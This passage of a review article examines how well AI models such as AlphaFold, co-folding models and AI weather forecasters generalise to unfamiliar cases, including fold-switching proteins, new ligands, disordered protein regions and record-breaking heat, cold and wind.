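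They then tested AlphaFold on seven proteins with an alternative shape that was probably absent from the training data, generating about 280,000 more structures. AlphaFold correctly predicted the alternative shape of one of the seven. Five were distant relatives of the familiar RfaH, and the successful prediction was for the one whose switching region most resembled RfaH's. The sixth, Sa1, is an engineered protein that changes shape with temperature, and none of the predictions matched its second shape. The seventh was the human protein BCCIPα, which shares 80% of its sequence with another protein, BCCIPβ, but has a completely different structure. More than half of the AF-cluster predictions for BCCIPα had the structure of BCCIPβ, and none had the correct structure.

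Seven proteins are far too few to prove that AlphaFold needs to have trained on the second shape, even though the success rate fell from 35% to one in seven (14%). A method with a true success rate of 35% would get at most one of seven right about 24% of the time. The seven are also not independent, since five belong to one family, and BCCIPα may not switch folds. The count also leaves out low-confidence predictions. AF-cluster produced both shapes for four of the five RfaH relatives, but those successes are hard to trust because it also produced helical tails for two of five control proteins that don't switch.

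### Memorisation or physics?

Experiments on how AlphaFold 2 arrives at its answers provide better evidence of memorisation. Chakravarty and colleagues gave it the tail of RfaH alone, with no related sequences and no recycling, so it could not work out from the input which residues had evolved together. All 25 predictions were helical bundles, but in the laboratory the isolated tail folds into a sheet. The helical form is probably in the training data as part of the whole protein, so the simplest explanation is that the network associates this sequence with that structure.

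A second experiment used the whole protein and its alignment. On the first pass, AlphaFold 2 predicted the sheet form, in line with the alignment, but the tail became helical over later passes. Each pass draws a fresh sample of the alignment, but every one of those samples gave a sheet when the team ran it on its own, so the sampling doesn't seem to explain the change.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold 2 might have learned something like an energy function, a way of telling which shapes are physically stable. Chakravarty and colleagues mention earlier work in which its coordinate-building module picked out the correct structures from varied candidates for 283 proteins. But when they used the same approach to choose the more stable shape of each fold switcher, it was right half the time, no better than chance. Whatever the module has learned about energy seems to help it reject bad structures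 but not choose between two real ones.

CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained without the alternative shapes of proteins, offers a more direct test. Lee and Porter report that it predicted 57% of the withheld shapes correctly. Most of its successes involved small or moderate changes, such as one part of a protein rotating against another, which leave most contacts between residues unchanged. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) used CFold to study fold switchers. Lee and Porter report that it systematically failed on these proteins.

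Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, dispute the memorisation account. They argue that small groups of sequences within an alignment contain evidence for the second shape, and that AlphaFold 2 uses it. When they shuffled the columns of those groups, which should destroy the evidence, correct predictions became less frequent. Lee and Porter replied by running 12 of the groups through CFold. None of the 1,200 structures it produced matched an experimental one.

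That reply is strong but not decisive. CFold was trained on less data than AlphaFold 2, so it may be worse at using small and unusual alignments, although it does predict the main shape of the same proteins from their full alignments. Lauren Porter is also an author of the benchmark, the CFold study and the review, so much of the case for memorisation comes from one laboratory.

AlphaFold can also apply a memorised structure to a new sequence. Another method, AFSample2, found the missing shape of Sa1, but Chakravarty and colleagues point out that a related sequence with that shape was probably in the training data. Applying a known structure to a new sequence can also go badly wrong, as Lee and Porter show with pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of a human immune protein. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both predict that it has the same structure as the mature protein, but its real structure is substantially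 different and resembles nothing in the training data. Like BCCIPα, it would pass a check based on sequence similarity.

### New binding partners

Drug developers usually need to know both a protein's shape and where a small molecule, or ligand, will sit on it. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and the Boltz models predict the protein and its ligand together. On PoseBusters, a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025).

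Škrinjar and colleagues argue that such scores depend heavily on test cases that resemble the training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes published after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four main models they tested. They compared each complex with the training complexes and scored its similarity from 0 to 100. For each pair, the score multiplies the proportion of the binding pocket they share by how closely their ligands match in position, volume and chemical features. An 80% pocket overlap and a 50% ligand match give a similarity of 40. On this measure, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes score above 50.

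For AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix alike, the success rate fell as similarity fell. One possible explanation is that unfamiliar complexes are harder for any method. To check, the team ran a conventional docking program, which uses physics-based scoring to fit a ligand into a fixed protein structure, and gave it the true shape of the protein and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes don't seem to be inherently harder. (This is a control and not a fair contest, because nobody has the true bound shape in advance.)

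The models had trouble mainly with placing the ligand inside the pocket. Finding the pocket was not the main obstacle, and they usually predicted the protein correctly. AlphaFold 3 predicted the arrangement of residues around the pocket with a local accuracy above 0.8 for 92% of the complexes. In the most familiar cases, copying the ligand's position from the closest training complex did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. In the least familiar cases, the successes came mainly from ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as variants of the molecules that many enzymes need to work.

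More training data has not clearly solved this problem. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, was trained on structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 entries. The extra data made more of the test complexes familiar, but Škrinjar and colleagues saw no discernible gain on the unfamiliar ones. Boltz-2 is the only model with later training data that they scored themselves, though the developers of two other recent systems, OpenFold3 and PEARL, have used Runs N' Poses to look for biases in their own models.

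Masters and colleagues altered the binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit. They started with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. In one version, they replaced every residue in the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket completely. In a third, they swapped each residue for a chemically dissimilar one. All four co-folding models still placed ATP in its usual position in the glycine version. In the other two, they mostly placed it in or near the pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

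The training data included ATP bound to CDK2, so the team repeated the test on a complex it did not include, the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor correctly in the normal protein and kept it there through all the changes. The team also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among its more confident predictions, 78% had the ligand in the right place before the changes, and between 42% and 52% still had it there afterwards.

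The drop from 78% shows that AlphaFold 3 responds to the contents of the pocket, though far less than expected from the chemistry. Changing the ligand also had mixed effects. When the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar to weaken its binding, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket at once, AlphaFold 3 did so gradually and Boltz-1 barely moved it. Nobody has measured where the ligands would go in these altered proteins, so the expected answers rest on chemical reasoning. That reasoning is sound in the extreme cases, since a pocket full of phenylalanine has no room for ATP. But co-folding models have to put the ligand somewhere, and these tests are very different from ordinary use.

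Results from a drug discovery project are more encouraging. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions against unpublished structures of Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of 489 new ligands within 2 ångströms of their correct positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a conventional docking program. AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled the Mac1 ligands published before the model's training ended.

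This result seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, perhaps because the two studies measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the molecules' chemical structures, whereas Runs N' Poses compared how molecules sit in the pocket. A chemically new molecule that binds to Mac1 in the usual place and way would count as unfamiliar on the first measure but could well count as familiar on the second. The pocket was familiar, since up to 326 Mac1 structures with ligands were already public. When a ligand forced Mac1 to change shape, AlphaFold 3 usually failed to predict the change. It predicted 4 of 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twists and none of 20 in which a loop swings open.

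Results are less favourable for peptides, short chains of amino acids that also bind to proteins. In *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction*, every co-folding method did substantially worse on complexes chosen to differ from its training data. The docking program HADDOCK produced a high-quality answer on its first attempt for 73.7% of them, although that test didn't require it to account for the protein changing shape.

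### Which kinds of novelty matter

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, on both a new protein family and new ligands. The test used 253 complexes of G protein–coupled receptors, a large group of drug targets in the cell membrane, and none belonged to a receptor family in the training data. The predicted core of the receptor was off by only 1.44 ångströms on average, but the top-ranked position for the ligand was within 2.5 ångströms of the true one in just 37% of cases. Boltz-2 showed no statistically significant improvement on the 180 complexes outside its own training data.

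The receptors were new families with an old fold, since the training data included several hundred other receptors with the same bundle of seven helices. That probably explains why the protein part went well. The ligand errors showed no clear trend with the similarity of either the receptor's sequence or the ligand's chemistry to the training data, so neither measure would have told a user which predictions to distrust. (The study's lead author and two others work at Schrödinger, which sells physics-based modelling software, and the paper recommends using such software to refine the predictions. In its tests, this corrected 45 of the 84 poses that were wrong but in the right pocket.)

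The evidence suggests that a new fold reduces accuracy moderately if the protein has many relatives, because the alignment still provides much evidence about which residues touch. Orphans lack that evidence, though how much accuracy they lose is poorly measured. A second shape is a worse problem, because the alignment tends to provide more evidence for the main one. New ways of binding a ligand are also a serious problem, and Škrinjar and colleagues offer a plausible reason: billions of known sequences carry evidence about protein shape, but co-folding models have no comparable source for ligands and must learn how they bind from a much smaller stock of solved structures.

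## Disordered protein regions, where there is no single structure to score against

All the proteins discussed so far had at least one definite structure to compare a prediction with, but a disordered region has none. Nearly two-thirds of human proteins contain such a region, according to Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023) in *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2*.

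### Residues without coordinates

An X-ray experiment averages over the many copies of a protein in a crystal. If part of the chain lies differently in each copy, it blurs in the average, and experimenters usually leave its residues out of the structure they deposit. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) shows a nuclear pore complex with 1,854 residues missing in this way.

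The lDDT score can't use atoms missing from the experimental structure. Suppose a protein has 300 residues and the experiment located 200 of them. If two programs agree on those 200, they get the same score even if one draws the other 100 as a loose chain and the other draws them as a helix. Similarly, a network trained to bring its predicted atoms closer to the experimental ones gets no direct correction where the experiment found no atoms. A high CASP average is therefore weak evidence of how well a program predicts disordered regions, even those in CASP proteins.

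The correct answer for a disordered region is a distribution of shapes, called a conformational ensemble. A laboratory therefore cannot solve a single structure to score the prediction against, as it can for an orphan protein or a new fold.

Whether a program recognises that a region is disordered is easier to score. The usual reference is DisProt, a database whose curators collect evidence of disorder from published experiments. The main benchmark built on it is the Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder (CAID), a counterpart of CASP. Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, caution that no ground truth exists for all forms of disorder. In one of their reference sets, circular dichroism supports more than a quarter of the disordered residues. This method measures how much helix and sheet a sample contains overall,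 so it can't by itself show which residues are disordered. Some annotations also cite disorder predictors' output as supporting evidence, which makes the reference less independent of the methods it is used to score.

### Ribbons and false helices

AlphaFold 2 usually draws a disordered region as an extended ribbon around the folded part of the protein and gives it a low confidence score (pLDDT). Experienced users interpret the ribbon as a missing prediction rather than the region's real shape.

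AlphaFold 3 instead generates coordinates with a diffusion module. During training, the module receives atomic positions with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. It learns local geometry from small amounts of noise and the overall arrangement from large amounts. To make a prediction, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. The result is one sample from a distribution of possible structures, and each sample has sharp local detail even when the network is uncertain where the atoms belong. In the earlier example of wind at either 10 or 30 metres per second, this kind of model would predict 10 or 30, not the average of 20. For the same reason, AlphaFold 3 can give a disordered region a neat, compact structure that the protein doesn't have.

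Abramson and colleagues call this false order, or hallucination, the biggest technical problem with the diffusion approach. To reduce it, they added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2, to the training data. Those structures show disordered regions as long extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate them. They also adjusted the ranking of candidate structures to favour those with more surface exposed to water. They report that the added training data greatly reduced false order. The remaining false order typically has very low confidence, but it can lack the ribbon-like look that warns AlphaFold 2 users.

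This remedy trains AlphaFold 3 to draw disordered regions the way AlphaFold 2 does. It adds no experimental evidence about what those regions do, and if AlphaFold 2 drew a false helix in one of the added structures, AlphaFold 3 may have learned that too. AlphaFold 3's developers also found that running it with different random seeds does not approximate the range of shapes a protein takes in solution.

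AlphaFold 2 does predict false helices. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) examined its predictions for 273 DisProt proteins that have no experimental structure, and calculated the share of disordered residues it had placed in helices or strands. They also gave each protein a packing signature by counting each residue's neighbours within 10 ångströms and taking the 25th and 75th percentiles of the counts. The maximum share was 80%, found for signatures in which the two numbers are close together, such as (10, 12) and (14, 15).

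Most of the false structure in these proteins was long helices, whose geometry explains the signature. A helix rises about 1.5 ångströms per residue, so a residue in the middle of an isolated helix has about six neighbours within range on each side, or 12 in all, and nearly every residue along the helix has the same count. In a well-folded protein, the core is more crowded than the surface, so the two percentiles are further apart, typically around 15 and 21.

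The study therefore gives users a specific kind of prediction to distrust, but it doesn't establish how often AlphaFold 2 invents structure in disordered regions generally. The count also ignores pLDDT, so it includes helices that AlphaFold 2 had itself marked as doubtful. (The paper's methods section describes counting residues that DisProt does *not* list as disordered. The results and the figure caption describe the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

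Some suspicious helices have high confidence scores. Sarti and Cazals built their own score for how plausible each residue's packing is and applied it to 23,393 predicted human structures. In 3,711 of them, at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT confidence score of 70 or more but a very low plausibility score. Long, bent helices were the most common cause. They could not measure their score's accuracy in the usual way because they don't know how many of the labels they trained it on are wrong.

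### Low confidence as a prediction of disorder

Although AlphaFold predicts some false helices, it is one of the better tools for finding disordered regions. Piovesan and colleagues used data from the first CAID round to test two simple ways to identify disorder from an AlphaFold 2 structure. One treats low pLDDT as disorder and worked best at a cutoff of 68.8. The other measures how exposed the residues are to water, averaged over a window of 25 residues, since a disordered region predicted as a ribbon touches little of the rest of the protein.

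The exposure score was the most accurate method in the comparison when only residues seen in an experimental structure counted as ordered. It was still in the top five when every residue without a disorder annotation counted as ordered. The pLDDT score identified too few fully disordered proteins, because AlphaFold 2 always gave them some residual structure, while the exposure score identified too many. Piovesan and colleagues warn that this was not a true blind test and may overestimate performance. For instance, they chose the cutoffs using the benchmark data.

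The third CAID round comes closer to a blind test, because it used proteins whose disorder annotations were not public when the teams built their methods. Its main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen disordered residue scores higher for disorder than a randomly chosen ordered one, so guessing would give 0.5. The assessors compared 117 variants of 68 programs. On the set that counts only experimentally observed residues as ordered, the best AUC was 0.955. AlphaFold 2's exposure score came third with 0.950 and AlphaFold 3's came fifth with 0.947, while their pLDDT scores came 11th and 13th. Mehdiabadi and colleagues noticed that AlphaFold 3 often gives a higher pLDDT where AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were lower, which may explain AlphaFold 3's slightly lower rank.

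That set leaves out 38% of the residues because their status is uncertain. A second set counts residues without a disorder annotation as ordered, but excludes those for which the evidence of disorder is missing X-ray coordinates. On this set, neither AlphaFold program made the top ten, and the best AUC was 0.885. Some of the supposedly ordered residues are probably disordered ones that nobody has studied, so a correct prediction can count as a mistake. Even so, AlphaFold's high rank holds only where the reference separates clear disorder from clear order. (Two of the assessors, Damiano Piovesan and Silvio Tosatto, also developed the AlphaFold-based scores.)

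Wilson, Choy and Karttunen (2022), in *AlphaFold2*, agree that AlphaFold 2 distinguishes disordered regions well, but they found that the accuracy depends on which feature of the predicted structure is used to identify disorder.

None of these tests checks the coordinates. AlphaFold can correctly identify a region as disordered and still draw a ribbon that doesn't show how compact the region is or which of its parts briefly come into contact.

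### Regions that fold on binding

Some disordered regions take a definite shape when they bind to a partner or when their surroundings change. This conditional folding may explain many of the helices that are predicted with high confidence but look like mistakes. According to *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Alderson and colleagues found that disordered regions with a pLDDT of at least 70 have deeper and better-conserved alignments than those below 50, as would be expected if evolution had preserved a structure there.

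The same paper extends the idea to regions with a pLDDT between 50 and 70. It separates "near-predictive" stretches, which may be close to a real structure, from "pseudostructure", which only resembles one. Unlike pseudostructure, the near-predictive stretches had good alignments and were associated with regions known to fold on binding.

Piovesan and colleagues turned this pattern into a predictor of binding regions. They looked for residues that are exposed, as in a disordered region, but have a high pLDDT, as in a folded one. With both exposure $A$ and pLDDT $L$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

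$$B=\begin{cases}A & \text{if } A\le 0.581\\ 0.581+0.419\,L & \text{if } A>0.581\end{cases}$$

and a score of at least 0.773 indicates binding. An exposed residue with a pLDDT of 0.9 scores 0.96 and passes. One with a pLDDT of 0.4 scores 0.75 and doesn't. In their tests, this matched the best specialised method.

In the third CAID round, the AlphaFold 2 version again did well at finding binding residues in whole proteins, with an AUC of 0.772 against 0.776 for the winner. But much of that task is telling disordered residues from ordered ones. When the assessors asked only which disordered residues bind, the best method scored 0.641, and neither AlphaFold version was in the top ten. A confident helix in a disordered region is therefore useful but not strong evidence that the region binds something.

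The predicted shape is not always the right one, either. *How AlphaFold2 Predicts Conditionally Folding Regions* (Anbo, Sakuma and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2 models with segments known to fold on binding and sorted the results into three classes, for good, intermediate and poor agreement.

Conditional folding makes it hard to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a region is disordered on its own and becomes a helix when it binds to a partner. Given only the first protein's sequence, AlphaFold 2 predicts a helix with high confidence. That prediction is false for someone studying the free protein, but it may be correct and valuable for someone designing a drug to block the partner. The output doesn't specify which conditions it applies to, so anyone scoring it against DisProt has to choose one of these readings.

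### The 22% figure for AlphaFold 3

This ambiguity affects a prominent statistic. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Lee (2026), in *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, write that AlphaFold 3 incorrectly predicts ordered structures for 22% of disordered residues. The figure appears to come from Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, who measured something different.

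Gopalan and Narayanan selected 72 DisProt proteins that were more than 75% disordered and had a known role in some biological process. They generated 15 structures for each, using three random seeds and five outputs per seed, and counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70. The results hardly varied between seeds, so repeating a run would not have exposed the mistakes. They sorted the residues into three groups:

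| Share of all residues | Result |
|---|---|
| 68% | The prediction agreed with DisProt |
| 10% | AlphaFold 3 predicted order in a disordered region that DisProt records as able to change structure |
| 22% | Other disagreements, which the researchers call hallucinations |

The 22% is a share of all residues, not just disordered ones. It includes errors in both directions, because the researchers also counted low confidence in an ordered region as a hallucination. If the whole 22% were false order, it would be at most about 29% of the disordered residues, since at least three quarters of all residues were disordered. If it were all false disorder, the only false order would be the 10% in the middle row. The overall percentages don't show how the 22% is split between the two kinds of error.

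The division between the second and third rows is also inconsistent, because DisProt had no annotation about changes in structure for 45 of the 72 proteins. A confident prediction in any of their disordered regions counted as a hallucination, whether or not the region folds on binding. By this definition, more than 70% of the residues were hallucinations in FapB and FapC, which assemble into amyloid fibres, and in the von Hippel–Lindau tumour suppressor, which folds when it joins its partner proteins. AlphaFold 3 may have been predicting the assembled forms.

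Gopalan and Narayanan ran 17 of the proteins through AlphaFold 3 again, this time with molecules the proteins normally bind. The labels, ordered or disordered, stayed the same for 89% of residues. This could mean that AlphaFold 3 already predicts the bound form when it receives the protein alone, or that the partner has little influence on the prediction. An example from Abramson and colleagues favours the first explanation. Cereblon, a folded protein, is open on its own and closed when it binds certain drugs, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases. Alpha-synuclein, a disordered protein, doesn't fit either explanation. Only 38% of its labels stayed the same, and AlphaFold 3 predicted more disorder when the partner was included.

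### Scoring an ensemble

A program that predicted a whole ensemble could state how much of the time a region spends as a helix, and under what conditions. Researchers can test such a prediction without observing any single shape. For each shape $x_k$ in the ensemble, they calculate what an instrument would record, average the results using the predicted share $w_k$ of each shape, and compare the average with the real measurement. A common measure of the mismatch over $M$ measurements is

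$$\chi^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k\,d_j(x_k)-d_j^{\text{obs}}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where $d_j(x_k)$ is the calculated value of measurement $j$ for shape $x_k$, $d_j^{\text{obs}}$ is the observed value and $\sigma_j$ is its uncertainty. A result near 1 means that the ensemble fits about as well as the experimental noise allows.

Small-angle X-ray scattering, one source of such measurements, depends on the overall size of the molecules in solution. It reflects the average of the squared radius, so if half the shapes in an ensemble have a radius of 20 ångströms and half have a radius of 40, that average is 1,000 and the apparent radius is 31.6 ångströms. An ensemble in which every shape had that radius would match the measurement equally well. The full scattering curve contains more information than the radius, but not enough to recover the individual shapes.

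Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) can help distinguish these two ensembles. In one technique, researchers attach a magnetic label to one residue and measure its effect on others. The effect falls with the sixth power of distance, so the moments when two residues are close dominate the average. If a pair is 15 ångströms apart in the compact shapes and 60 in the extended ones, its apparent distance is about 17 ångströms, compared with 45 if the pair is always 45 ångströms apart in the uniform ensemble.

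CASP's 2024 round included predictions of ensembles. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that it had too few targets for firm conclusions, but that results were generally poor when no related structure was available as a template. Detailed models of alternative conformations usually had low accuracy. A protein with a few distinct shapes is easier to predict than a disordered region with thousands, so there is little reason to expect better results for disordered regions.

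Even a good fit to scattering and NMR data would not prove that an ensemble is correct, because many different ensembles can produce the same averages. The fit is weaker evidence still if researchers adjusted the shares $w_k$ to match the same data. NMR also gives little detail about the timing of the movements, according to Mehdiabadi and colleagues. Data collected at one acidity or with one binding partner may not apply to another.

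Rare shapes are especially hard to check. Forecasters can compare a weather ensemble with a new outcome every day, so over many days a proper score can reward the correct probabilities. But most protein experiments average over an enormous number of molecules at once. If 1% of the molecules in the uniform ensemble shrank from 31.6 ångströms to 20, the apparent radius would fall by only 0.1 ångströms, which a scattering experiment would struggle to detect. A prediction could therefore fit the scattering data well and still omit the compact shape, even if it is the only one a drug binds to.

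## Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather lets researchers test AI models on temperatures and winds more extreme than any in their training data for that place and month. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that ECMWF's physics-based HRES forecast beat leading AI models on such records. In an October preprint, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite for newer AI models. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), also an October preprint, reached a similar but more qualified result.

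The disagreement is partly about different models, and also about what a single-valued forecast means, which cases to score and which weather record to trust.

### Records set in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, relative to ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017. They looked only at land outside Antarctica, at midnight and noon Greenwich time. They compared HRES with three deterministic AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai.

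Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is), and all three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost every lead time. The gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

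The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In its two-day forecasts, HRES underpredicted heat and wind records only mildly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the equations behind HRES have no such limit.

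HRES still performed best in every variation of the test. The team repeated the test for 2018, when conditions in the tropical Pacific were very different, split the results by season and climate zone, kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell, and replaced calendar months with a moving 31-day window. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that run on ECMWF's live data. For this comparison, they used HRES-fc0, the starting state of the HRES forecast, both to pick the records and to score every model. HRES again performed best, even though this version of GraphCast had received extra training on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

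All of these AI models are deterministic. The team expects probabilistic AI models to "likely face similar extrapolation challenges", because developers train them on the same ERA5 data, but had not tested this. Sebastian Engelke, a member of the team, is more hopeful in a news report on the study, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). He says that probabilistic models are more likely to capture a record because they produce several possible futures. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three AI models belong to an "older generation".

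### Why a perfect average underpredicts records

The main objection to the idea of a soft cap is that developers trained these models to minimise squared error, which teaches them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average will be less extreme than outcomes selected for being extreme.

Suppose that the temperature's departure from normal, $Y$, is the sum of a part $\mu$ that a perfect forecaster can know and an unpredictable part $\varepsilon$. The two parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances of 3 K² for $\mu$ and 1 K² for $\varepsilon$. The best possible forecast of the average outcome is $\mu$. When this forecast is 3 K above normal, the outcomes also average 3 K above normal, so it has no bias to correct.

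Now select the days by their outcome. For bell curves, the average forecast on days that turned out to be $y$ above normal is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu\mid Y=y]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,y=\frac{3}{4}\,y$$

On days that reached 4 K above normal, the forecast averages 3 K above normal, which is 1 K too low. On days that reached 8 K, it averages 6 K, which is 2 K too low. Some of the heat on very hot days usually comes from variation that no forecaster can predict.

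The shortfall is always a quarter of the anomaly, so it grows linearly, much as Zhang and colleagues observed, even though this forecaster has no cap. The formula comes from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015). Van Velthoven and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require bell curves. For any fixed forecast information, raising the threshold for what counts as extreme never reduces the average shortfall. They add that real data mix many forecast situations, so the observed curve may not follow this rule exactly.

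The same example explains why the AI models forecast too few records. The temperature is more than 4 K above normal on about 2.3% of days, but the perfect forecast of the average is that high on only about 1.0%. A forecast of the average should therefore cross a high threshold less often than the weather does.

GraphCast can forecast temperatures above the local heat record. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with records taken from 1979 to 2019. GraphCast's two-day forecasts exceeded the heat record 3,888 times, compared with 7,754 times in ERA5, and about three-quarters of the forecast records also occurred in ERA5.

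The objection explains less about HRES, which simulates a single future. Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES did better on records because a single run doesn't shrink towards the average. That accounts for the number of records it forecast, since a realistic simulation should cross a threshold about as often as the real weather does.

It doesn't account for the smaller errors. Suppose HRES were a random future consistent with everything a perfect forecaster knows, $\mu+\varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ has the same variance as $\varepsilon$ but is independent of it. On days that reached 4 K above normal, $\varepsilon'$ would average zero, so the run would average 3 K, just like the perfect average forecast. But it would have more scatter, so its RMSE on those days would be about 1.66 K, compared with 1.32 K for the average. A random run should therefore do worse on records than a perfect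 average, but HRES did better than the AI models.

Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest that HRES does not behave like a random run. For more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, it was warmer than the average of IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A random run from a symmetrical distribution would be warmer about half the time. HRES may have been more accurate, or more likely to forecast extremes. It may also have benefited from being scored against its own starting states.

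### Scores that reward exaggeration

Picking cases by outcome also favors forecasters who exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues simulated one forecast that gave the correct average outcome and another that always added 2.5 to it, on a scale where outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the exaggerated forecast had a mean squared error of 6.96, against 0.67 for the unexaggerated one. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

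The forecaster's dilemma arises when people check forecasts only after a disaster. Always predicting disaster is then a good strategy, and an honest forecaster looks incompetent. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) finds that even sorting forecasts into groups by their outcomes biases the evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and added two safeguards. In the first, they compared precision (the share of forecast records that happened) with recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast) while shifting each model's forecasts up or down, which helps compensate for a muted forecast. HRES still performed better.

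As a second safeguard, the team selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and the live-data version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. This avoids the dilemma, but it leaves far fewer cases, covers only one AI model and omits every record that either model missed.

Probabilistic forecasts allow a cleaner solution, which is to fix the threshold in advance and score every case, including those in which no record occurs. The Brier score can do this for the question of whether a record will fall. The threshold-weighted CRPS also takes into account how far the temperature goes beyond it. It is the ordinary CRPS with the integral starting at the record, $t$:

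$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=\int_{t}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{o\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Suppose the record is 40 degrees, and each day has a 10% chance of reaching 42 degrees and otherwise reaches 38. On a scale where lower is better, a forecaster who states these chances scores 1.62 on record days and 0.02 on other days, an average of 0.18. A forecaster who predicts 42 degrees every day scores 0 on record days and 2 on other days, an average of 1.8. Scoring only the record days would therefore favor the second forecaster, whose average over all days is ten times worse.

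### AI ensembles and the heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues used both scores to compare IFS-ENS with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. WeatherGen is the live version of GenCast, which generates each possible future from random noise, much as AlphaFold 3 generates atomic positions. WeatherNext 2 was trained to minimise the CRPS. They tested forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, with HRES-fc0 as the reference. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for that grid cell, month and hour of the day.

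The comparison also included a post-processed version of IFS-ENS, which used the ensemble's past forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to correct its usual bias and spread for each grid cell and lead time. Weather services routinely make these corrections, so this version is a more realistic baseline than the raw ensemble.

| Forecast | Brier score for heat records, 72 hours ahead | Records above every ensemble member | Records observed per record forecast |
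|---|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS-ENS, post-processed | 14% lower | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% lower | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% lower | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The ranges in the third column cover the different lead times. For roughly two in five heat records, none of the 50 IFS-ENS runs was as hot as the reference. In London in July 2022, all of its runs were still too cool 12 hours before the peak, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

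Post-processing cut the share of missed records to about the level of the AI ensembles and achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement in Brier score. Much of the raw ensemble's weakness on heat records therefore came from correctable errors in its surface temperatures, so comparing AI with the raw ensemble overstates what AI adds. The AI ensembles still had better Brier and threshold-weighted scores than the post-processed ensemble, and their forecasts matched the observed number of records more closely.

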